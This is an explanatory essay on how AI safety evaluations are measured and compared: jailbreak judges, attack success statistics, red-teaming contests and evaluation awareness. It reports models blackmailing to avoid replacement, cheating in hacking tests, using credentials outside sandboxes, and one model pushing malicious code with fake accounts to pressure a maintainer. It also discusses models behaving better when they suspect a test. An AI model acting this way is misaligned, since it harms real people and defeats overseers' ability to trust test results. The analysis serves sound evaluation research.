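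Judges do make uneven errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance. The judges rarely made that mistake with other models.

Testers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Rearranging the formula gives a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which returns 0.5 for both models in the table. But to find the error rates, they would have to check a sample of responses by hand for every model, and probably for every kind of attack, since some attacks produce strange output that judges misclassify. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each, and found that studies rarely do.

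A judge's errors distort the scores more as safeguards improve. For example, a judge might catch 90% of successful attacks but also count 5% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rates for two models are 1% and 2%, the measured rates will be about 5.9% and 6.7%. Attacks succeed twice as often against the second model, but the scores are nearly the same, and about 85% of the "successes" recorded against the first model are false alarms.

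False alarms are even more damaging when a test allows many tries. If a judge miscounts 1% of refusals as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses all 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one recorded failure. A judge good enough for a single-response test may therefore be useless for a best-of-100 test.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They tried eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models, with the same 50 requests for each, and scored the results in three ways:

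- A phrase list counted a response as a success if it contained none of a set of refusal phrases.
- A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gave each response a risk score.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, checked whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Its success rate over all three models was 96.0% when judged by the phrase list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. It was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the least successful by the third. The researchers found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses simply translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm.

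The phrase list clearly failed there, but that doesn't mean the language model was right everywhere, or that it was just the strictest of the three judges. Attacks based on fictional scenarios scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. The study had no human labels for the individual responses, so we can't tell from it which judge made more mistakes.

Its results also show that the order of the models can depend on the judge. Under the rewriting attack, the phrase list gave attack success rates of 100% for Qwen3-8B, 98% for Vicuna and 66% for Llama 2, so Qwen3-8B looked weakest. The language model gave rates of 4% for Qwen3-8B and 64% for Vicuna, which would make Qwen3-8B the safer of the two.

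Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores how serious each successful attack is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much ability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A model with a few severe jailbreaks could then be rated less safe than one with many trivial ones.

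### Requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Sent once, as written, the requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and between 80% and 94% of the time in some categories. Either the models had hardly any safeguards in those categories or something was wrong with the requests.

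Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had singled out political activities as a category where attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time despite an explicit ban.

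Requests like these penalise a model for being useful. A model that answers the question about dating apps gets a worse score than one that refuses it, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

One remedy is to test only with unambiguously harmful requests. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) collected such requests, mainly about weapons capable of mass harm, and found that attacks succeeded less often on them than on older sets. Another is to test for excessive refusal too. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) rewards models for refusing harmful requests, including under common kinds of attack, and for answering harmless ones. This penalizes models that refuse everything, but a single index can give the same score to a cautious model and a permissive one, so readers need separate scores for harmful and harmless requests.

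The choice of requests matters even when they are all plainly harmful. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) sent 363 attack prompts to four models, in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Panels of nine native speakers rated how harmful each response was. Overall, attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% against GPT-5, 33.4% against Qwen Omni and 41.2% against Pixtral Large.

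Yet the choice of prompt explained more of the variation than the choice of model. In Ford and colleagues' statistical model, a prompt one standard deviation more effective than average had about six times the odds of producing a more harmful rating. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 multiplied the odds by only 1.3, but switching to Pixtral Large multiplied them by almost ten. If one laboratory had tested Claude on these prompts and another had tested GPT-5 on a different set, the difference between the sets could easily have outweighed the difference between the models.

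Giving every model the same prompts removes that problem, because a hard set is then hard for all of them, but a prompt may still suit one model's particular weaknesses. In English, attacks succeeded against Pixtral Large 50.5% of the time and against Qwen Omni 31.2%. In Spanish, the rates were 32.0% and 35.6%, so the order reversed. The two panels may have had different standards, but each panel rated all four models, and a lenient panel would have lowered both rates. Neither order is wrong, because each ranks the models for a different group of users.

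### Identical attacks or adapted attacks

The obvious way to compare safeguards is to attack every model in the same way. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, did this in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark applies widely known attacks to every system, uses the same judges, and reports a "resilience gap", the difference between the share of acceptable responses without attacks and the share with them.

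A smaller gap between a model's scores with and without attacks does not always mean a safer model. A model that falls from 99% acceptable responses to 80% has a gap of 19 points, while one that falls from 75% to 65% has a gap of only 10 points but misbehaves more often under attack. The larger difficulty is that developers can also read about public attacks, then train a model to refuse those particular attacks or add a filter that recognises them. The model then gets a low attack success rate, but an attacker with a slightly different idea may still get through.

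Fixed attacks can favour a model by accident too. In the results from Nguyen and colleagues, persuasion attacks succeeded on all 50 requests to Vicuna and 36% of requests to Qwen3-8B, according to the language-model judge. Attacks based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% for Vicuna and 50% for Qwen3-8B. The second difference is only nine requests, so it could be chance, but a test that used only one of these types of attack would have seemed to show clearly which model was safer, and the answer would have depended on the type used.

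Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that tests with fixed attacks create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. Zou works at Gray Swan, which sells adaptive testing and so has an interest in the argument. The argument is still hard to dispute for serious misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon won't stop after one refusal. They will abandon attacks that fail and refine those that nearly work.

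Attacks adapted to each model differ in strength, just as elicitation does. If one team breaks model A after a week and another team fails to break model B in a day, B may have better safeguards or may just have been attacked for less time.

A third option is to measure the attacker's effort instead of trying to hold it constant. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in July 2026. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombines them automatically. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions, looking for "universal" jailbreaks. These are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber or chemical weapons. Each model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

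Finding an attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate measured over an arbitrary number of tries, and judge errors alone are unlikely to explain a cost gap of more than two hundredfold. FAR.AI acknowledges that the method has limits. The prices are for a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's software. Expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, and this multiplier differs between models, so the cost gaps might be different for experts. The leaderboard also can't rank the top two models, because both are listed only as "more than $14,000",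 which could mean $15,000 for one and a million for the other.

### Attacks from a public contest

Gray Swan combines the two approaches. It runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prize money, then uses attacks from those contests to test new models. In an early contest, held with AISI in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks across 22 models, whose names it hid from the participants. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest returned in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

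The results appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. They use both single messages and longer conversations, and have results for 54 models. The score is the chance that an attack breaks the model within one attempt. These were the figures for three models released in November 2026:

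| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

With this method, attackers do most of their adapting before the test. Contest participants refine their attacks against real safeguards, so the attacks should be stronger than a list from the public literature. Each new model is then tested on a prepared benchmark, so its score depends less on how hard someone worked to attack it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them, even by accident. The contests also hide the models' names, which makes it harder for participants to target a famous model or use what they already know about it.

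An attack works best on the model it was developed against. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks carry over to other models. If all the attacks in a benchmark were developed against one model and still worked on it, that model would look two to seven times easier to break than an equally robust one. Drawing attacks from contests with many models reduces this bias, but a model released after the contest still has an advantage because nobody has yet looked for its particular weaknesses.

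Keeping a benchmark's items private doesn't rule out hardening either. Thousands of contest participants know which attacks worked for them, and a developer can learn from a contest without seeing the benchmark. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to developers. A developer that buys them may fix the kinds of weakness that the public benchmark tests for. Its model would then be safer against those attacks, though perhaps not against others.

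Scores based on a single attempt are easy to compare, but they only describe an attacker who stops after one try. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. The model with the lowest score for one attempt may not have the lowest score for 50, as the example of models A and B showed.

The contests give a second measurement, in which people adapt to each model as they go. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so the overall break rate was 2.8%. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

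A 38-fold difference across that many messages isn't just random noise, but it could still partly reflect which participants attacked which models. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, so the rates depend heavily on where those people spent their time. Even a 0.3% success rate can mean many successful attacks. If participants had spread their messages evenly, each model would have received about 219,000, and the hardest one to break would have been broken more than 600 times.

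### What few or no successes can prove

As safeguards improve, testers see fewer successful attacks, and sometimes none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much testers can conclude from such results. If attacks succeed at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none. For 520 attempts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, that rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 attempts, it is 0.14%.

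No successes in 520 attempts is decent evidence that a model's true attack success rate is below 1%, but little evidence that it is below 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would show no successes in 520 attempts 59% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to get that chance below 5%.

Kaur also asks how much a result should shift our beliefs between two possible attack success rates. If a model's true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result in 520 attempts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A single successful attack would be more informative in that case, because it is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. One successful attack outweighs a clean record only when successes are rare enough, though testers often assume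 it always does. At a true rate of 1%, we would expect about five successes in 520 attempts, so seeing just one would favour the 0.5% rate.

Comparing two models' attack success rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate is 0.5% and another's is 1%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. Small counts are easy to overinterpret. If two models are equally robust and attackers break them three times in total, over equal numbers of independent attempts, all three breaks will fall on the same model a quarter of the time.

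Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage in Gray Swan's tracker came from 500 independent attempts. On chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% would be 7 successful attacks and GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% would be 11 or 12, so chance could easily explain why Astra ranks ahead of Sol. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% would be 28 or 29, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between it and the other two.

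These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but test prompts seldom are. Testers often write a family of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

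Repeated responses to the same prompt cause a similar confusion. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, at least one response was more harmful than a standard refusal, so the rate per prompt is 1.2%. The rate per response is closer to what a user would experience. It could be from 4 to 20 in 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%, because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Another developer could report the rate per response for an identical model and appear to have done better.

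Adapted attacks have to be counted differently. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Reporting a failed campaign as "no successes in 100 attempts" would count one failure a hundred times. A second trial requires somebody else to start again from the beginning.

A single attack campaign can still give strong evidence about a model's safeguards. If a team breaks 90% of models with weak safeguards and 10% of models with strong ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a model with strong safeguards. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a success to give equally strong evidence that a model's attack success rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team breaks 90% of models with weak safeguards and 85% of models with strong ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against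 strong safeguards. A team's success rate against weak safeguards is therefore not enough to determine how much evidence its failure provides.

Testers can estimate the first of the two rates by running the same procedure on a model they know is vulnerable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attackers break them. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough.

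For very rare failures, no realistic number of fixed prompts is enough. Even if a model passed 100,000 independent prompts without a failure, the odds that its failure rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000 would fall by less than half. At the higher rate, an attacker who could automate 100,000 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That is too high if the harm is help with a weapon of mass destruction, and Kaur argues that in such cases developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

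## Why do tests of a model's behaviour not carry over to the next model?

A propensity test works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Capture-the-flag hacking challenges depend less on this, because a model that knows it is being tested still has to break into the computer. But in a test of honesty, a model that recognises the test can give the honest answer, whatever it would tell a real user. So a scenario that worked well on one model may reveal little about its successor, because the successor may recognise it as a test.

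### How a scenario wears out

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, one of the researchers, describes closing off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach its goal. If a later model blackmails much less often in the same scenario, it may have better values, but there are at least four other explanations.

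Training data is one reason a test result may not carry over to the next model. People discussed the study widely online, so the later model may have been trained on descriptions of its scenario and the moral that commentators drew from it. Developers may also deliberately train models on similar situations, which could teach a general principle or only the right answer to this case.

The model may also recognise a test it has never read about. An inbox that contains both a threat and the means to remove it looks contrived. The computer system can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

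Third, the model may find a shortcut and never face the choice the test is meant to present. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. A model that did this during a propensity test might find the scenario's script or its scoring rules.

Finally, the model may be so capable that the scenario gives it little reason to resort to blackmail. The researchers could rule out only the alternatives they thought of, and a model that negotiates better might persuade the company not to replace it. It might also recognise that blackmail would fail. In November 2025 AISI cautioned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might not catch.

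When testers suspect any of this, they write new scenarios, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. They can run older models on the new scenarios too, but that doesn't always make the comparison fair. If they revised the scenarios until the new model misbehaved, it will look worse than an older model they didn't tune the scenarios for.

Test results can stop being comparable between models even when the plots of the test scenarios stay the same. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Anthropic added real computer tools to the audit for this model. Nearly all the model's safety measures improved, and its evaluation awareness (recognition that it is or may be in a test) was about 30% higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Unless Anthropic also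 reran Opus 4.6 with the new tools, the improvement could come from the model, the tools or the higher evaluation awareness.

### Cheating in hacking tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. A language model read the full record of each run in AISI's hacking tests and flagged cheating attempts. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed using examples that people had found by hand.

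All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Mythos Preview. That is about 67 runs against 37, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap if the runs were independent.

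But AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, and its monitor may make more errors on some models than on others, as judges in safeguard tests do. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts and half of Mythos Preview's, the true rates would both be about 16%. Uneven detection is plausible because the models cheated in different ways. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the test or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking the models afterwards did not make up for this, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

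The cheating rate also depends on how many tasks a model can solve honestly. If two models each cheat on 30% of the tasks they can't solve honestly, they are equally willing to cheat. But if one can't solve half the tasks and the other can't solve a fifth, their cheating rates are 15% and 6%. In the study's most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve, and the model ran code it had written on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

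AISI found that rates did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Testers therefore can't predict the next model's rate by extrapolating from previous models.

### The fall from 39% to 3%

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Help Net Security, which reported the figures, also said that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

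Chance can't explain the large fall. Even with only 100 scenarios per model, two models equally likely to break out would almost never produce 39 violations and 3. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% could easily be chance unless the sample is very large. Testers would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Nearly all of the decline happened before Mythos 5.2 existed, so that model's unusually high level of suspicion can't be the cause. But Opus 5.5 may have been more suspicious than Mythos 5, and that could have caused the decline.

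cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects some relevant figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In Anthropic's automated audits, internal signs that a model treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, appeared in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 36% comes from these audits rather than the sandbox test, but we can use it to illustrate how much awareness might matter. Suppose Opus 5.5 recognised the sandbox test in 36% of scenarios and never broke out in those, so all its violations came from the other 64%. If the scenarios it recognised were a random selection, its rate without any recognition would be 3.3% / 0.64, or about 5%, and most of the improvement would be real. If it would otherwise have broken out in all of them, its rate would be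 3.3% + 36%, or about 39%, which is the same as Mythos 5's rate and so no improvement.

The truth is probably between the two, but the second assumption isn't absurd, because the most tempting scenarios may also look the most like tests. To narrow the range, we would need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published almost nothing about this for Mythos 5.2, not even whether awareness of being tested makes its behaviour better or worse.

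The figures also don't show whether a model has learned to respect boundaries in general or only in sandboxes. Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which its models attacked systems outside their tests before it released Mythos 5.2, so it had good reason to train against this kind of behaviour. A model could learn to leave stray passwords alone and still overstep in situations that look different. Scores on one kind of rule-breaking had already proved a poor guide to another. According to *Section 4a*, Mythos Preview's rate of "hacking" on desktop computer tasks, when told not to, was 3.8%, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. Mythos 5, released two months later, broke out in 39% of the sandbox scenarios.

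Another possibility is that the newer models had less need for outside credentials. This would be easy to check if Anthropic published how often each model finished the task within the rules.

### AISI's replays of its July incident

AISI has data that distinguish between more of these explanations. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

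*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident. The researchers took the record of the run as it stood just before the model submitted the code and condensed it into a summary, as models do on long tasks to save space. They then edited the summary in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. From there, they either let a model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

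After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every run with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A test that only asked Mythos 5 about an attack would have made it look much safer than a test that let it act.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often continued attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

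In the replays, all the models started from the same point in the middle of Mythos 5's attack, so the others inherited a plan they might never have made. In a second experiment, the researchers let each model make its own plan in 100 simulated hacking challenges that each opened with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, why it held back in the cases where it didn't try, and how often it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

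| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
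| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack that was already under way, but almost never delivered one of their own. Readers who saw only one of the two experiments would form quite different opinions of these models depending on which one they saw.

The two zeros in the table also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly didn't attack because it judged an attack to be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it expected to fail. A more capable successor with GPT-5.5's inclinations could therefore attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

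For the Claude models released after Mythos 5, the attack rate fell from 60% to 1% or less. The scenarios were the same, so they can't explain the drop. A lack of skill probably doesn't explain it either, at least for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

The remaining explanations for the later models' better behaviour are better alignment and greater awareness of being tested, and AISI's data can't show which is right. During the challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The later Claude models showed much higher awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic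 and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness explains the better behaviour.

Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack, including in any runs where it wrote nothing about being tested, which favours training as the explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such runs there were and whether the model had suspicions it didn't write down.

Suspicion and good behaviour could also have a common cause. A model that considers who might get hurt is also more likely to detect that the scenario is staged. Careful models would then express more suspicion and attack less, even if the suspicion had no effect on their behaviour. To find out, testers would have to vary only the suspicion, for example by running the same scenarios with more and less convincing details.

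Awareness can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack, thinking nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that AISI left it out of the replays, and its 32% in the second experiment is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated, so a model's belief that its target is fake may be wrong. On this reasoning, testers should give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour when a model can easily tell that it is being tested.

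### When another model writes the scenario

AISI's researchers ran the 100 challenges with Petri, a tool Anthropic first released in 2025. Petri uses one language model, the auditor, to simulate the tested model's environment. AISI gives the auditor a written description of a scenario, called a seed, and the auditor makes up a plausible result for every command the tested model issues. The scenario can then adapt to whatever the model does, which a fixed script can't do, and no real people are at risk. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, also writes the scenarios from a description of the behaviour testers want to measure.

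AISI gave every model the same 100 seeds, always used Opus 5 as the auditor, and scored every run by how far it progressed through the same stages of an attack. But the auditor improvises after the tested model's first command, so no two runs are the same.

The auditor's improvisation can affect the score. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that a captcha (a test to keep out bots) had blocked its attempt to open a GitHub account. If the auditor puts a captcha in front of one model and lets another sign up freely, only the second gets a real chance to attack. Random differences like this should roughly even out over 100 scenarios, but a consistent tendency to make things easier for models that work in a particular way would not.

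Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, and four of the other seven came from the same developer. Claude models might find a world written by Claude more convincing than other models do. That could help explain why the OpenAI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol called their results fabricated more often than any Claude model did. Or the OpenAI models might be better at spotting fakes. AISI used only one auditor, so its results fit both explanations.

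The same limitation makes it hard to say how stable the ranking is. GPT-6 Astra also ranked above the other two OpenAI models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), but that study also used Petri, so the agreement is a weak check. A stronger check would run the same seeds with an auditor from another developer, then run fresh seeds with the original auditor. The gap between 60% and 1% would probably remain in both tests, but the gap between Opus 4.8's 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7% might not, especially as Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text, which may have lowered its rate.

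### Reading a model's activations

A transcript contains only the suspicions that a model writes down. To find the others, developers examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A simple way to do this is with a probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here the h's are activations and the w's are weights. To choose the weights, researchers record activations while the model reads two kinds of examples, such as obvious tests and ordinary conversations, and look for the weights that best separate the two kinds. A score above some cut-off counts as a sign of awareness.

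A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. If a new model has a different number of activations, the old weights can't be applied to it. Even if the number is the same, training from scratch gives each activation a new role, so the old probe would produce a meaningless score. A probe may still work if the new model is only a lightly retrained version of the old one, but researchers have to check. Other methods have the same limitation, including those that first break the activations down into recognisable features, because researchers must learn the features separately for each model.

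Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 and its predecessors are hard to compare for this reason. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. The published percentages count transcripts that score 6 or more. The scale is the same for every model, but Anthropic has to fit the tools to each one. The rise from 36% for Opus 5.5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2 could mean that the newer model is more aware, or that the tools detect awareness more reliably in it.

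Comparison is harder still when the unit of counting changes. Failure-First's analysis of the Mythos Preview system card reports that 7.6% of audit turns showed awareness that was visible only in the model's activations. The later figures count whole transcripts. If each transcript had 20 turns and awareness occurred independently in each turn, about 79% of transcripts would contain it. If awareness always lasted through a whole transcript, only 7.6% would. So we can't tell from these figures whether awareness rose or fell between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2.

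Checking the instruments is difficult because nobody knows for certain when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers could at least test the instrument on cases where each model states its suspicion openly, and publish how many of those it detects and how often it wrongly flags ordinary conversations.

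## What can be compared in the reports that developers publish?

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, often with scores for older models and competitors' models in the same table. The scores in one table can still come from different test procedures.

The best-documented case is SWE-benchVerified, a public software benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix problems in real software. A program checks each repair by running tests. The tasks aren't dangerous and the scoring needs no human judgement, so the benchmark should be easy to run the same way everywhere.

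Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For the Claude 4 models, it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and switched off reasoning. It seems to have kept that set-up until Claude Opus 4.5, whose score is an average over five trials. For Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it went back to five trials, at maximum reasoning effort.

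OpenAI changed its method less. From o3-mini until it stopped using the benchmark, it ran a subset of 477 tasks and, where it gave details, averaged four trials. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5, but for Gemini 3 it averaged ten trials, apparently on all 500 tasks.

The number of trials changed often but matters least, because these scores are averages. If a model solves 80% of the tasks on average, run-to-run variation gives its score a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of at most 0.8 percentage points with five trials and 0.4 with 25.

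The missing tasks can matter more. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. We can therefore learn very little from a gap of a point or two between an OpenAI score and an Anthropic score.

Changes to tools and reasoning are the most serious because they change what the score measures. If Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5, part of the gain may come from switching reasoning on. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a table of SWE-bench Verified scores for several models. Only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had matching set-ups.

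OpenAI has changed how it aggregates answers on AIME, a mathematics competition. For o1, it took the most common of 64 answers to each question. For o3 it took the most common of eight, and by GPT-5 it seems to have dropped voting and added tools. Voting can raise a score considerably. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, it would score on average 60% on that question with a single answer, about 71% with a vote of eight and about 95% with a vote of 64. OpenAI warned in a footnote that readers shouldn't directly compare scores with and without tools.

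### Biology tests in three system cards

Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to check, because developers often keep the questions private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the chemical and biological tests in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what a reader needs to know about such a test: the threat, the questions and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance and the developer's interpretation.

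For most of the tests, two of the researchers rated the report separately and then settled disagreements with the third. They also sent their ratings to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM. STREAM came out after the reports, so the study shows what developers chose to disclose, not whether they broke a rule.

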